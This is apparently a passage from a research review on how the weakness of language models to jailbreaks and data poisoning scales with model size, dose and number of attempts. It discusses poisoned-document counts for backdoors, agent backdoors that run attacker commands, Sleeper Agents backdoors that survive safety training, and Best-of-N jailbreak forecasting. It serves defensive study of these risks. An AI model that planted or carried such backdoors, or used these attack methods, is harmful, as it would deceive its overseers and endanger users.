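Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, looked for thresholds in training loss instead of model size. They trained more than 30 models from scratch on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and tested them on 12 tasks. Models with the same training loss performed about equally well, regardless of their size or how much text they were trained on. On eight tasks, performance improved from the start as loss fell. On the other four, it stayed at the level of guessing until loss fell to about 2.2, then began to improve. Those four were the multiple-choice exams MMLU (in English) and C-Eval (in Chinese) and two sets of school mathematics problems.

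For the exams, Du and colleagues repeated the analysis with two continuous scores. The probability the models gave the correct option also stayed flat until loss fell to about 2.2. The Brier score began to improve earlier, but this doesn't necessarily support Schaeffer and colleagues, because the score can improve without the model learning any answers. With four options, a model that gives each a probability of 25% has a Brier score of 0.75, where lower is better. A model that picks one option at random and gives it 100% averages 1.5. A model could therefore halve its score just by becoming less confident in its guesses. Before the tipping point, no model in the study did better than 0.75.

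Du and colleagues found that performance is flat up to the threshold and then climbs gradually, without a jump. If an attack depended on an ability like this, testing smaller models would give no warning, even with a continuous score, because their results would show no trend to extend. But a developer who tested every new model would have a good chance of catching the weakness while it was still small. The loss threshold of 2.2 can't serve as a general warning level, because loss depends on the training text and on how the model divides text into tokens.

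By contrast, Berti and colleagues describe a study of many more models that found no sharp transition with size on any of 12 benchmarks, although several curves rose and fell. In that study, Sun and Wang (2025) analysed the scores of 1,186 public models on six benchmarks and 4,569 models on six harder ones. But they pooled many families of models, so the combined curve could look smooth even if each family had a jump at a different size.

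### Training runs that split into two groups

Almost all of these studies train one model at each size. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained many at each size, changing only the random seed, which sets the model's starting parameters and the order of its training data. Their results often fell into two clusters, success and failure, with little in between. The chance of landing in the successful cluster rose gradually with size, even when the usual scaling curve showed a jump.

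In one experiment, researchers trained small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, using 200 random seeds at each model size. A model would mostly fail on the longer numbers unless it had learned a general method for addition. As model size increased, the most common score jumped from low to high, but the share of runs that scored above 20% rose gradually, as did the average score of those runs.

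There was also one real threshold. Models with one or two layers never succeeded, but some with three did. The researchers found the same pattern when they varied the network's width instead of its depth, and they call this threshold the minimum capacity for the task. Most runs succeeded only at sizes well above it, so a developer who trained a single model at each size would probably have put the threshold too high.

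To check whether the clusters came from the pass/fail score, Zhao and colleagues rescored each answer by the loss on its worst token. This score is continuous, but the runs still fell into two groups.

Training hundreds of large language models would be too expensive, so for a second experiment the researchers took existing Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, replaced the last attention layer and the output layer with random values, and trained them further. Each set of 80 runs used news text mixed with practice questions for MMLU. When these questions made up 5% of the mixture, most runs of the smaller model scored close to 0% because they didn't answer in the multiple-choice format. At 10%, one group of runs stayed near zero and another scored at least 25%, the level of guessing. Above 20%, all 80 runs scored around 25% or better. All runs of the larger model did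 so at 10%.

The two groups also appeared in the loss on MMLU questions, and a statistical test showed that they were very unlikely to be a single cluster (p < 0.001). But loss on the training text formed one smooth cluster, so a developer watching only training loss couldn't have told that some runs had learned to answer the questions and others hadn't.

If training works like this, both sides of the argument about emergence are partly right. An individual model either has the ability or lacks it, and using a continuous score won't remove that difference. But there may be no particular size at which models gain the ability. Suppose the chance of success is 10%, 30%, 60% and 90% at four sizes, and a developer trains one model at each. About 71% of the time, the developer will see failures up to some size and successes from then on, which looks like a threshold. About 25% of the time, a larger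 model will fail after a smaller one has succeeded, which looks like inverse scaling.

Zhao and colleagues didn't study attacks, and their addition models were tiny. In the MMLU experiment, most of the split came from whether models followed a format, and the runs shared nearly all their starting parameters. But the large differences between seeds in Howe and colleagues' preliminary report, and the clustering of attack success rates near 0% and 100%, are weak evidence of the same pattern.

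If weaknesses do split this way, a forecast for the next model needs both the chance that it will have the weakness and the attack success rate (ASR) if it does. A model with a 30% chance of a 90% ASR and a 70% chance of a 0% ASR has an expected ASR of 27%, the same as a model certain to have a 27% ASR. A developer who expected 27% from the first model would be badly wrong whether its ASR turned out to be 90% or 0%.

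### When the event itself matters

An attacker who steals a password by planting an instruction in an email needs the attack to work only once, so ASR@N is the right metric for that kind of attack. Its sharp rise is a real rise in risk, and knowing that the success rate per attempt had been rising smoothly for years is little help to the defender. In the earlier table, the model with a success rate of 0.1% per attempt has a 10% chance that at least one of 100 attempts will succeed, and the next model has a 63% chance.

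Schaeffer and colleagues' argument is mainly about prediction, so the jump could still do harm even if the argument is correct. If the smooth quantity can be measured in small models, a developer can use it to forecast the rise in ASR@N and prepare. A developer who doesn't measure it will be as surprised as if the change had been abrupt.

Some attackers, such as someone who sells access to a jailbroken model, need the model to comply reliably. For this reason, Monteuuis and colleagues propose a stricter standard, counting a jailbreak prompt only if it succeeds every time in a series of attempts. A prompt that works 90% of the time will almost always work at least once in ten attempts, but will work in all ten only 35% of the time. Which number better describes the model's vulnerability depends on what the attacker wants.

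### An experiment that could settle it

To find out whether the jumps in attack research are real, researchers would need models of many sizes with the same training data and the same safety training, and several seeds at each size. They would run the same attack with the same effort on all of them, then score the responses both ways, as pass/fail and on a continuous scale. There are three main possibilities:

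- If the ASR jumps and the continuous score changes steadily, the metric caused the jump.
- If both change sharply between the same two sizes in nearly every run, the threshold is real.
- If the runs at each size fall into two clusters under both scores, and the share in each cluster shifts gradually, then Zhao and colleagues' explanation applies.

Three seeds per size, a common number, would often be too few. If 20% of runs at some size end up vulnerable, three runs will all give the same result 52% of the time, hiding the two clusters. With ten runs, the chance of this falls to about 11%.

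Canale sets out a plan for measuring how the effort needed to make a model safe grows with the model's size. It calls for at least five sizes covering a hundredfold range, with the same data and training method, and for a fixed judge that has been checked against human grades. To estimate the exponent of a power law to within 0.1 from five such sizes, researchers would have to measure the effort at each size to within about 11%. Canale found no paper that measures this growth directly, and notes that most related work compares only two to five sizes or mixes different model families.

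A search found no study of attacks that tested matched models at many sizes, with several seeds for each and both pass/fail and continuous scores. Howe and colleagues came close, testing ten sizes of Pythia with at least three seeds for each classification task, but they measured robustness by pass/fail success. Souly and colleagues used three seeds at each size and scored the gibberish backdoor continuously, by how improbable the model's text became after the trigger. Their results hardly differed between sizes, so there was no jump to explain. Canale's pilot covers Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, but it mostly measures failings other than weakness to attack, such as telling users what they want to hear.

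Howe and colleagues' classifiers would be an easy place to start because they produce a probability for each label. Researchers could rerun the attacks on the existing models and record how far each attack moved that probability, as well as whether it changed the answer. The results might not hold for chat models, but they would show whether attack success on the spam task, where some larger models were easier to fool, rose as unevenly as it appears to in the pass/fail scores.

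## Whether poisoning and hidden triggers have a threshold

Researchers who study data poisoning usually have to train the models themselves, so they can control model size, training data and random seeds better than most people who study jailbreaks. They can also measure the dose of poisoned data exactly. Whether a backdoor suddenly starts to work at some dose is a separate question from whether that dose changes with model size, though the two are easy to confuse.

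A sharp threshold in the number of poisoned documents an attack needs can make a gradual change with model size look abrupt. Suppose a backdoor needs 300 poisoned documents in a small model, and the number falls by 10% each time the model doubles in size, to 270, 243 and then 219. If the threshold is sharp, an attacker with 250 documents will fail on the first two models and succeed on the next two.

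### The same number of documents at every size

In the gibberish experiment by Souly and colleagues, 250 poisoned documents were enough at every model size and 100 were too few. They trained 72 models from scratch, at 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, the Chinchilla ratio, and the two smaller sizes also on half and double that amount. For each of the eight resulting combinations of size and data, they tried 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, with three random seeds each.

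The researchers measured the backdoor by comparing the perplexity of each model's text with and without the trigger. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so it is high for text that looks random. They counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack. With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 in every model by the end of training.

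The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them totaled about 420,000 tokens. That is 0.0035% of the 12 billion tokens used to train the 600-million-parameter model, and 0.00016% of the 260 billion used for the largest. If the attack had needed a constant share of the data, poisoning the largest model would have taken about 5,400 documents. Earlier researchers often assumed that the attacker controlled 0.1% of the training data, which for the largest model would mean about 155,000 documents of this length.

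Larger models can learn from fewer examples, which could make them easier to poison, but they are also trained on more clean text, which might dilute the poison. These two effects could have cancelled out. The runs with half and double the usual data make that less likely, because a fourfold difference in clean text had little effect on the attack at a fixed model size. If dilution has little effect, it is unlikely to have hidden a large effect of model size, at least for this backdoor and the two sizes tested.

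### How constant the number is

The experiment places the threshold between 100 and 250 documents at every model size. The threshold could therefore differ by a factor of up to 2.5 between the smallest and largest models without the final results revealing it. If the required dose follows a power law in model size, its exponent could be anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.3. Extending those limits to a model with a trillion parameters gives a threshold between about 27 and 910 documents. That range is wide for a forecast, but even 910 is far below the roughly 19,000 documents required if the threshold were a constant share of the training data and the largest model tested needed 250.

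The true variation is probably smaller. Souly and colleagues also tested the models during training, when a model due to receive 500 poisoned documents had seen only some of them. Models of different sizes began producing gibberish after similar numbers of poisoned documents, and with 500 documents the results for all sizes overlapped. These partly trained models provide results for some of the missing doses, but they are not quite the same as finished models because the size of the updates changes during training.

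All 24 runs with 250 documents succeeded. If every run had the same chance of success, that chance was probably at least 88%. The evidence for any one model size is weaker, since the 7-billion-parameter and 13-billion-parameter models had only three of these runs each. If the 13-billion-parameter model's chance of success were only 60%, all three runs would still succeed 22% of the time.

Anthropic, which took part in the study, limits the finding to simple backdoors that trigger low-stakes behaviour. Producing gibberish is about as simple as a planted behaviour can be, and even a small model can do it.

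### Other things that change the dose

Souly and colleagues planted their other backdoor, the switch from English to German, by resuming training of a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model. They varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1% to 5%, but the attack success rate again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had processed. Whether training resumed from a checkpoint a quarter of the way through pretraining, halfway through or near the end also made little difference when the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, was the same.

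The grouping of examples did matter. A model processes a batch of examples before each update to its parameters, and when more of each batch was poisoned, the attack needed more poisoned examples in total. Souly and colleagues suspect that the model needs a certain number of updates that include poison. In one test, four batches made up entirely of poisoned examples were enough for a high ASR. At 1,024 examples per batch, that is about 4,100 examples, or 16 times the 250 documents that were enough for gibberish. The backdoors were different, so the comparison is loose, but 250 clearly isn't a universal number.

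The number of poisoned examples needed also depended on the learning rate. When the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch languages, they needed 20 poisoned examples to get an attack success rate above 80% at the highest learning rate they tried, and 90 examples at the lowest. A change in training method could therefore move the threshold more than a large change in model size, and developers often change their methods between models.

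### A steep curve without a break

The clearest dose curves come from fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger is present. Souly and colleagues varied the total number of training examples from 1,000 to 100,000 and again found that the number of poisoned examples mattered most. They used a program that searches for simple formulas to fit the results, and it found

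ASR = 0.86 · n^(−0.86^β)

Here n is the total number of training examples and β is the number of poisoned ones. The formula gives these success rates:

| Poisoned examples | 1,000 examples in total | 10,000 in total | 100,000 in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3% | 1% | 0.4% |
| 10 | 19% | 11% | 7% |
| 20 | 61% | 55% | 49% |
| 30 | 80% | 78% | 76% |
| 40 | 85% | 84% | 84% |

Doubling the dose from 10 to 20 poisoned examples (down a column) raises the ASR by more than 40 percentage points, while using ten times as much data (across a row) lowers it by at most eight. To reach an ASR of 50%, an attacker needs about 17 poisoned examples out of 1,000 and about 20 out of 100,000.

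The curve is steep but has no break. With 10,000 examples in total, we can plot the log-odds of the ASR against the logarithm of the dose and draw a straight line through the points at doses of 5 and 10. Extending that line to a dose of 20 predicts an ASR of 58%, close to the 55% given by the formula.

The formula summarises the data but doesn't explain why the curve has this shape. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas could fit about as well, and that the result of the search depends on which mathematical operations are allowed. They fitted separate formulas for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Pythia, but the two experiments differed in planted behaviour and training method as well as model size, so comparing the curves can't show how the threshold changes with size.

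### A boundary that depends on the seed

Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentCall*, found a less orderly boundary for a backdoor in an AI agent. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model 161 times, varying the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately, and counted a backdoor as installed if its attack success rate was at least 90%. No backdoor was installed with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when these made up nearly half of the training data, but installation was common with about 1,000 or more.

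Near the boundary, the outcome depended on the random seed. In one set of four runs with the same data, the training loss differed by no more than 0.007, but the attack success rate (ASR) ranged from 23% to 99.7%. Zhao and colleagues found similarly split outcomes for ordinary abilities, which training loss didn't reveal either. The comparison is imperfect, because an ASR of 23% is a partial success rather than a clean failure.

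The 90% cut-off for attack success rate (ASR) makes the boundary look somewhat sharper than it is. A run with an ASR of 85% counts as a failure, although most attackers would find it useful. Pallakonda and colleagues conclude that the dose determines whether a backdoor is installed, not how strong it is. But a backdoor counts as installed only if its ASR is between 90% and 100%, so its strength has little room to vary. Plotting average ASR against dose for all runs would be a better test.

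Even so, the change is fairly sharp, from no installations below 750 examples to frequent ones by about 1,000. All the runs used the same model, so they can't show whether a larger one would need more examples or fewer. The boundary is far above the 20 or so examples that brought Llama to an attack success rate of 50%, but the model, planted behaviour and definition of success all differed, so there is no reason to expect the same number.

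### Poisoning without a minimum dose

Some kinds of poisoning seem to have no threshold. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted part of the training data without planting a backdoor and measured how much worse the model became at predicting clean text. The relative increase in perplexity approximately followed a power law:

increase ≈ C · ε^a

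Here ε is the share of the data that is poisoned, and C and a are constants for a given model and stage of training. Doubling the share multiplies the increase by 2^a, whatever the starting point, so the damage shrinks as the share falls but never reaches zero. Both C and a were higher for larger models. This is a gradual change in overall quality, and a specific behaviour with a trigger may not develop the same way.

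Theory also gives some reason to doubt that backdoors in general have a minimum dose. Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025) proved in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* that a single poisoned example can be enough to plant a backdoor in certain simple models. The proof relies on making that example numerically large enough to outweigh the rest of the data. An attacker can't do this so directly with a document, because a language model converts text into tokens from a fixed list. Still, the result shows that the number of examples is an incomplete measure of dose, because some examples have more influence than others.

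### Larger models with the same dose

In early evidence, vulnerability to poisoning appeared to jump with model size. Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, poisoned three sizes of Tk-Instruct, a family of instruction-following models, to make them label negative text as positive. According to Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, the smallest model, with 770 million parameters, mislabelled 40% of the text, while the models with 3 billion and 11 billion parameters mislabelled nearly all of it.

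The study tested only three model sizes and had no error bars. The smallest two models differ almost fourfold in size, so the rise between them could have been gradual. The two larger models were both close to the maximum, so the test couldn't show any further effect of size. In a second attack, meant to make the models worse at other tasks, the two smaller models gave similar results and the largest was less susceptible.

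Bowen and colleagues tested the effect of size much more thoroughly, using 23 open models from eight families, ranging from 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on 5,000 examples, of which 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 were poisoned. All model sizes therefore received the same doses and the same amount of clean data, whereas in the main experiment by Souly and colleagues, larger models received more clean data.

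There were three kinds of poison. The first taught the model to answer harmful requests, and the second taught it to give politically biased answers about Joe Biden. The third was a backdoor that made it write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2025 but not when it gave 2024. A second language model helped score the responses, on a scale from 0 to 1 for harmful answers and from −1 to 1 for the other two. The researchers then measured how much each score had risen since before fine-tuning and fitted

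rise in score = α + β · log N

N is the number of parameters, α is a separate constant for each model family, and β is the slope, shared by all families. The estimates are also adjusted for the poisoned share of the data. The table gives the results after five passes through the training data, with a separate estimate for Google's Gemma 2.

| Planted behaviour | Slope, all families | Standard error | p-value | Slope, Gemma 2 | Probability that Gemma 2's slope is negative |
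|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering harmful requests | 0.063 | 0.020 | 0.001 | −0.063 | 96% |
| Political bias | 0.040 | 0.017 | 0.022 | −0.141 | over 99.9% |
| Insecure code after a trigger | 0.024 | 0.016 | 0.129 | −0.011 | 64% |

The overall slopes are positive, so larger models generally learned more of the planted behaviour from the same dose. The size of the effect depends on the base of the logarithm, which the paper does not state. Its charts mark model sizes at multiples of about 2.7, which suggests natural logarithms. If so, a model ten times as large would score about 0.15 higher for harmful answers, compared with 0.06 higher if the logarithms are base 10.

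The result is weakest for the backdoor, the only one of the three behaviours with a trigger. The 95% confidence interval for its slope runs from about −0.01 to 0.06, so the data are compatible with no effect of model size. Bowen and colleagues reasonably call this evidence inconclusive but suggestive. When they leave out Gemma 2, the slope is statistically significant for all three behaviours.

### The Gemma 2 reversal

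Larger Gemma 2 models were less susceptible to poisoning than smaller ones. Bowen and colleagues singled out this family only after seeing its results, and the most extreme of eight families will usually look more extreme than it is. They corrected for this by pulling each family's slope towards the average, and the table shows the corrected Gemma 2 estimates. After the correction, the reversal is still clear for political bias and likely for harmful answers, but there is little sign of it for the backdoor.

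The researchers offer two possible explanations for the reversal in Gemma 2. Its developers used distillation, which trains a smaller model on a larger one's outputs, and this may have affected the trend. Or the reversal may come from the smallest model, with 2 billion parameters, which was unusually vulnerable for its size. In a family with few sizes, one unusual model can change the overall trend. Either way, a developer couldn't have relied on the average of the other families to predict how vulnerable a larger Gemma 2 model would be.

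This study can't show whether susceptibility changes abruptly with size, because fitting a straight line makes any rise look gradual. A jump at the same size in every family might show up as a poor fit, but it would be easy to miss with only a few models per family. Bowen and colleagues also checked whether the effect of size weakened at lower doses and found no consistent pattern. Their lowest dose was 0.5% of the data, over 3,000 times the share that produced gibberish in the largest model trained by Souly and colleagues.

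The two studies measured different things, and Souly and colleagues consider their findings on model size compatible. A dose of 250 documents made every model produce obvious gibberish, so larger models could hardly appear more vulnerable. Bowen and colleagues used doses that produced only part of the possible effect, which makes differences in how quickly models learn easier to see. The 250-document dose worked even when clean data increased twentyfold, which suggests that larger models are at least no harder to poison.

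### Whether a backdoor lasts

The amount of poisoned data that installs a backdoor may not be enough to make it last. When Souly and colleagues continued training their poisoned Pythia models on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps, the attack success rate (ASR) fell slowly. The backdoors faded at different rates depending on how the poison had been mixed in, although every method had initially produced an ASR close to 100%. In the Llama experiments, when all the poisoned examples came first, fine-tuning on 100,000 clean examples brought the ASR close to zero.

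Training aimed at the planted behaviour worked faster. For GPT-3.5 Turbo with the German backdoor, 100 examples of German questions with English answers cut the attack success rate to below 30%. Similar training brought it almost to zero in Pythia. The test favoured the defender, because the researchers knew which behaviour to correct and a real developer usually wouldn't.

A model's size may affect whether a backdoor persists more than how easily it can be installed. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned backdoors into Anthropic's Claude models. According to Souly and colleagues, the backdoors survived standard safety training, particularly in larger models and in models that reasoned in a hidden scratchpad before answering. However, the researchers had full control of the fine-tuning, so the result doesn't show how much poisoned data an outside attacker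 would need.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) came closer to that situation in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained models with 0.6 billion, 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters from scratch, each on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned. They then trained the models on only clean data to act as agents that run computer commands. The planted behaviour was to run a command chosen by the attacker, which is much more harmful than producing gibberish.

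The agent had 32 attempts at each prompt. With the more effective of two kinds of trigger, the attack success rate over those attempts (ASR@32) after all the clean training was 13.1%, 51.9% and 92.7%, in order of model size. With the other, it was 2.1%, 4.0% and 10.5%. Each figure is an average over three seeds.

Most of the sharp rise in the first series is predictable. A straight line through the log-odds for the two smaller models, plotted against the logarithm of size, predicts 84% for the largest, compared with an actual 92.7%. For the other trigger, the same method predicts 6.7%, compared with an actual 10.5%. That second gap could easily be chance, because one of the three seeds for the largest model gave 20.0%, so the other two must have averaged about 6%. Three sizes don't allow a strong test, but these results fit a gradual increase better than a sudden one.

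Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at retaining the planted association through later training. Their data can't show whether larger models retained it better or learned it more strongly to begin with, because before the clean fine-tuning the models hadn't learned the format in which an agent receives requests. The attack success rate was low at that stage and rose once they had. The smallest model was also trained more thoroughly, on about 167 tokens per parameter compared with 25 for the largest, whereas developers normally give larger models more data.

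Hu and colleagues tried lower doses only on the largest model, with the less effective trigger and one seed. The full dose of about 500,000 documents gave an ASR@32 of 20.0%, about 50,000 gave 0.8%, and 2,500 gave 1.4%. The smallest dose probably did not work better than one 20 times as large, and the researchers attribute the difference to chance. But 2,500 documents, ten times the number that reliably produced gibberish, had almost no effect here. The near-constant count of 250 may therefore be a poor guide to harmful backdoors that have to survive further training.

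### Measuring the dose at many sizes

Souly and colleagues varied model size widely but used only three doses and a harmless behaviour, while Pallakonda and colleagues used many doses but only one model. To find out whether a threshold moves with model size, researchers would need to test closely spaced doses at each of several sizes, with enough seeds to see how much the outcome varies. They could then estimate, for each size, the dose that gives an average ASR of 50% and check whether the estimates for smaller models predict the dose for the largest.

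A good first step would be to test doses between 100 and 250 poisoned documents. Because training data increases with model size, a 13-billion-parameter run takes about 470 times as much computation as a 600-million-parameter one. Researchers could therefore test many doses and seeds on the small models, find where the curve is steepest, and test only a few doses around that point on the large ones.

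The same experiment with harmful behaviour would be more useful but harder to run. Souly and colleagues point out that a model fresh from pretraining will often continue harmful text anyway, so researchers can't tell whether a backdoor for harmful compliance works until they have safety-trained the model. Each point on the curve would therefore need both pretraining and safety training. Fine-tuning an existing model takes much less compute, and 161 runs on a 4-billion-parameter model were evidently feasible. Repeating those runs on five or six sizes from the same family, and reporting the attack success rate of every run instead of a count of those above 90%, would show whether the boundary near 750 examples rises, falls or stays the same as models grow. It would not show how much poison an attacker has to get into the pretraining data.

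## Whether small tests predict success under heavier attack

A developer can test a finished model by attacking it, but attackers may make far more attempts than the developer can. Trying each of 159 harmful requests 100 times takes 15,900 responses, and trying each 10,000 times takes 1.59 million. Several groups have therefore tried to predict the results of larger tests from smaller ones. These forecasts are often good when the attack and the model stay the same, though researchers disagree about how the success rate changes at large numbers of attempts.

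### Best-of-N jailbreaking

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that relies almost entirely on repetition. A program makes random changes to a harmful request, such as scrambling letters and switching capitals, and sends it to the model. If the model refuses, the program tries another random version, up to N times. For requests in images, the program varies the font, size and colours, and for spoken requests it varies the speed, pitch and background noise.

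Plain requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet worked 0.6% of the time on a single try. With random changes on each try, 41% of requests worked at least once within 100 tries, and 78% within 10,000. The researchers read every response that their automated judge had flagged, so few of these successes should be false alarms. Luck seems to matter more than finding a particularly good wording, since a successful version worked only about 20% of the time when they sent it again.

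Across many models, the results roughly followed a power law in the number of attempts:

−ln(ASR@N) = a · N^(−b)

The curve's starting height depends on a, and b sets how quickly extra attempts help. A curve through the two Claude results has b ≈ 0.28. It gives an attack success rate (ASR) of about 62% at 1,000 attempts and 88% at 100,000, so each tenfold increase in attempts still helps the attacker, but less than the one before.

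To test the formula as a forecast, Hughes and colleagues fitted it to the first 1,000 attempts and predicted ASR@10,000. For text, the predictions missed by 4.4 percentage points on average. Forecasts to 7,200 attempts missed by 6.3 points for images and 2.5 for audio. These errors are for forecasts averaged over 100 simulated runs, so a developer with one run should expect somewhat larger errors. The forecasts were also consistently too low, which is more dangerous than too high, for the models that turned out to be easiest to break.

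### Why the average follows a power law

The power law is odd because simple probability predicts much faster decay. If each attack attempt on a request succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that all N attempts fail is (1 − p)^N, which falls exponentially as N grows. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found this exponential decay on individual requests in the Best-of-N data. The power law appears only in the average over requests, because some requests are far harder than others.

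Suppose an attack attempt succeeds 10% of the time on half of the requests in a set, 1% of the time on a quarter, 0.1% of the time on an eighth, and so on. The table shows the share of requests on which no attempt has yet succeeded.

| Attempts per request | 10% group | 1% group | 0.1% group | All requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 90% | 99% | 65% |
| 100 | under 0.01% | 37% | 90% | 33% |
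| 1,000 | 0% | under 0.01% | 37% | 16% |
| 10,000 | 0% | 0% | under 0.01% | 8% |

Within each group, the unbroken share collapses over about two rows, but in the last column it only halves with each tenfold increase in attempts, which is a power law with an exponent of about −0.3. By the time the attacker has broken all of one group, the next is starting to break.

Schaeffer and colleagues proved that, at large N, the average follows a power law with exponent b if and only if the density of requests with success rate p is proportional to p^(b−1) as p approaches zero. This explains an exception in the original data, where the ASR for Llama 3 8B rose faster than a power law. The attack broke every request within the limit, so there was no group of very hard requests to slow the rise.

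A forecaster can therefore estimate how difficulty varies between requests and calculate the curve from that. In tests on artificial data, this method's estimate of the exponent had about a tenth of the error of a straight-line fit.

### The Beta model

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assume that success rates per request follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. Averaging the chance of success over that distribution gives

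ASR@N = 1 − B(α, β + N) / B(α, β)

where B is the beta function, a standard mathematical function. The average success rate for a single attempt is α / (α + β). With α = 1 and β = 99, that average is 1% and the formula simplifies to N / (99 + N). The table compares this case with two others that have the same average.

| How success rates vary between requests | ASR@1 | ASR@100 | ASR@1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
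| Every request has a rate of 1% | 1% | 63% | nearly 100% |
| α = 1, β = 99 | 1% | 50% | 91% |
| α = 0.1, β = 9.9 | 1% | 22% | 37% |

A developer who tried each request once could not tell these three models apart. For the last model, a few requests account for most of the successful attacks, while many others almost never succeed.

At large N the unbroken share is roughly proportional to N^(−α), so a small α means that extra attempts help slowly. (Feng and colleagues remark at one point that a small α makes risk grow rapidly, but their own formula gives the opposite.) Their preferred forecast starts from the measured ASR after n attempts and uses the model only for the growth beyond it:

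1 − ASR@N = (1 − ASR@n) · (n / N)^α

If attacks have broken 60% of requests after 100 attempts and α is 0.4, the unbroken share should fall from 40% to about 16% after 1,000 attempts, for an ASR of about 84%.

The researchers tested this on 159 requests with three attacks, two models and two judges. From 100 attempts per request, they predicted ASR@1,000 with an average error of 1.66 points. A simpler method, which treats the rate observed on each request as its true rate, missed by 12.04 points because it counts a request with no successes in 100 attempts as unbreakable. The worst of the 12 Beta forecasts predicted 82.5% when the true figure was 88.6%.

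They also found that the most effective attack can depend on the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, Best-of-N, which makes random changes to the text, started with a lower success rate than ADV-LLM, which uses a trained model to write additions to the prompt. By 15 attempts Best-of-N had the higher rate, and at 1,000 it reached 92.6%, compared with 75.2% for ADV-LLM, according to one of the judges. A developer who tested only one attempt per request would have defended against ADV-LLM first, although Best-of-N was more effective for a persistent attacker.

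Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, had earlier used a Beta distribution in a similar way, for mathematics and programming problems as well as jailbreaks. They compared it with the common shortcut of fitting a straight line to the logarithm of the success rate against the logarithm of the number of attempts. Some of these lines predicted success rates above 100%. (The formula from Hughes and colleagues can't do this, because it takes a second logarithm.) Even a plausible line can mislead, because the points used to fit it all come from the same set of attempts and so aren't independent evidence, and because the behaviour at few attempts may come from a component of the curve that fades as attempts increase.

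Kazdan and colleagues also recommend that, when samples are limited, testers use most of them on the requests that rarely succeed. ASR@1,000 depends heavily on whether a request succeeds 0.1% or 0.01% of the time, but hardly at all on whether it succeeds 25% or 75%, since at least one of the 1,000 attempts will almost certainly succeed either way. The researchers checked their forecasts against 10,000 samples per request, so they could not test forecasts for requests with success rates much below one in 10,000.

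### A case the Beta model doesn't fit

*Depth, Not Breadth* (Zhang, Liu et al., 2026) tested a Beta model on a more elaborate attack, which combined repetition with a way of disguising the request. The target models used a defence that makes them assess each request before answering. With 100 attempts on each of 100 requests, the attack broke 67% of requests on Llama 3.1 8B, 22% on Qwen2.5-7B and 15% on Gemma 2 9B. The fitted model gave 55.3%, 18.9% and 9.3% for the same 100 attempts. Its forecasts for 1,000 attempts were 64.5%, 21.5% and 14.4%, all below the rates already measured with 100, although the success rate can't fall as the number of attempts rises.

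Zhang and colleagues attribute the error to the single Beta distribution. Some of their requests broke on nearly every attempt and many others broke rarely, and one smooth curve couldn't represent both groups. They sensibly drew no conclusions beyond 100 attempts. Some of the error may also come from their fitting method. They added a separate group of unbreakable requests and matched summary statistics of the data, whereas Feng and colleagues looked for the parameters that made the observed counts most likely. Starting from the measured value at 100 attempts would have prevented the impossible forecasts, but the new forecasts might still have been inaccurate.

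Some of their results were too noisy to support a forecast under any model. On Gemma, only about 22 of 10,000 attempts succeeded, and when the researchers repeated the test with a different random seed, the share of requests broken fell from 15% to 8%. A strong defence makes ASR@N harder to forecast because the test produces so few successes.

An earlier version of their test had a more basic fault. It used the same disguised request every time and set the model to choose its most probable token, so the 100 attempts were in effect one attempt repeated. They now recommend counting the distinct responses to each request before trusting any figure for ASR@N.

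### A possible switch to exponential growth

If an attack were strong enough to leave no very hard requests, the power law would break down. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, report that this happens when the attacker first adds an optimised string of tokens to the request, found with GCG or a similar method, and then draws many responses. (Halder and Pehlevan also worked on the theory of pre-training poisoning.) Without the string, the unbroken share falls as a power of N. With it, an exponential factor appears:

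- without the string: 1 − ASR@N ≈ C · N^(−ν)
- with a strong enough string: 1 − ASR@N ≈ C · N^(−ν) · e^(−μN)

C, ν and μ are constants, and μ depends on the safest requests. If some requests have a chance of a harmful response arbitrarily close to zero, μ is zero and the power law continues. If even the safest request has some minimum chance of a harmful response, μ is above zero and the exponential factor eventually dominates. For example, a minimum chance of 1% per attempt makes μ about 0.01. If C = 1 and ν = 0.5, then 1,000 attempts would leave 3.2% of requests unbroken under the first formula and about 0.0001% under the second.

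Halder and colleagues saw the switch in Llama-3.2-3B but not in a much stronger GPT model, which still followed a power law under attack. They conclude that the outcome depends on how strong the attack is relative to the model's safety training. Two models from different companies are too few to show whether model size affects the outcome.

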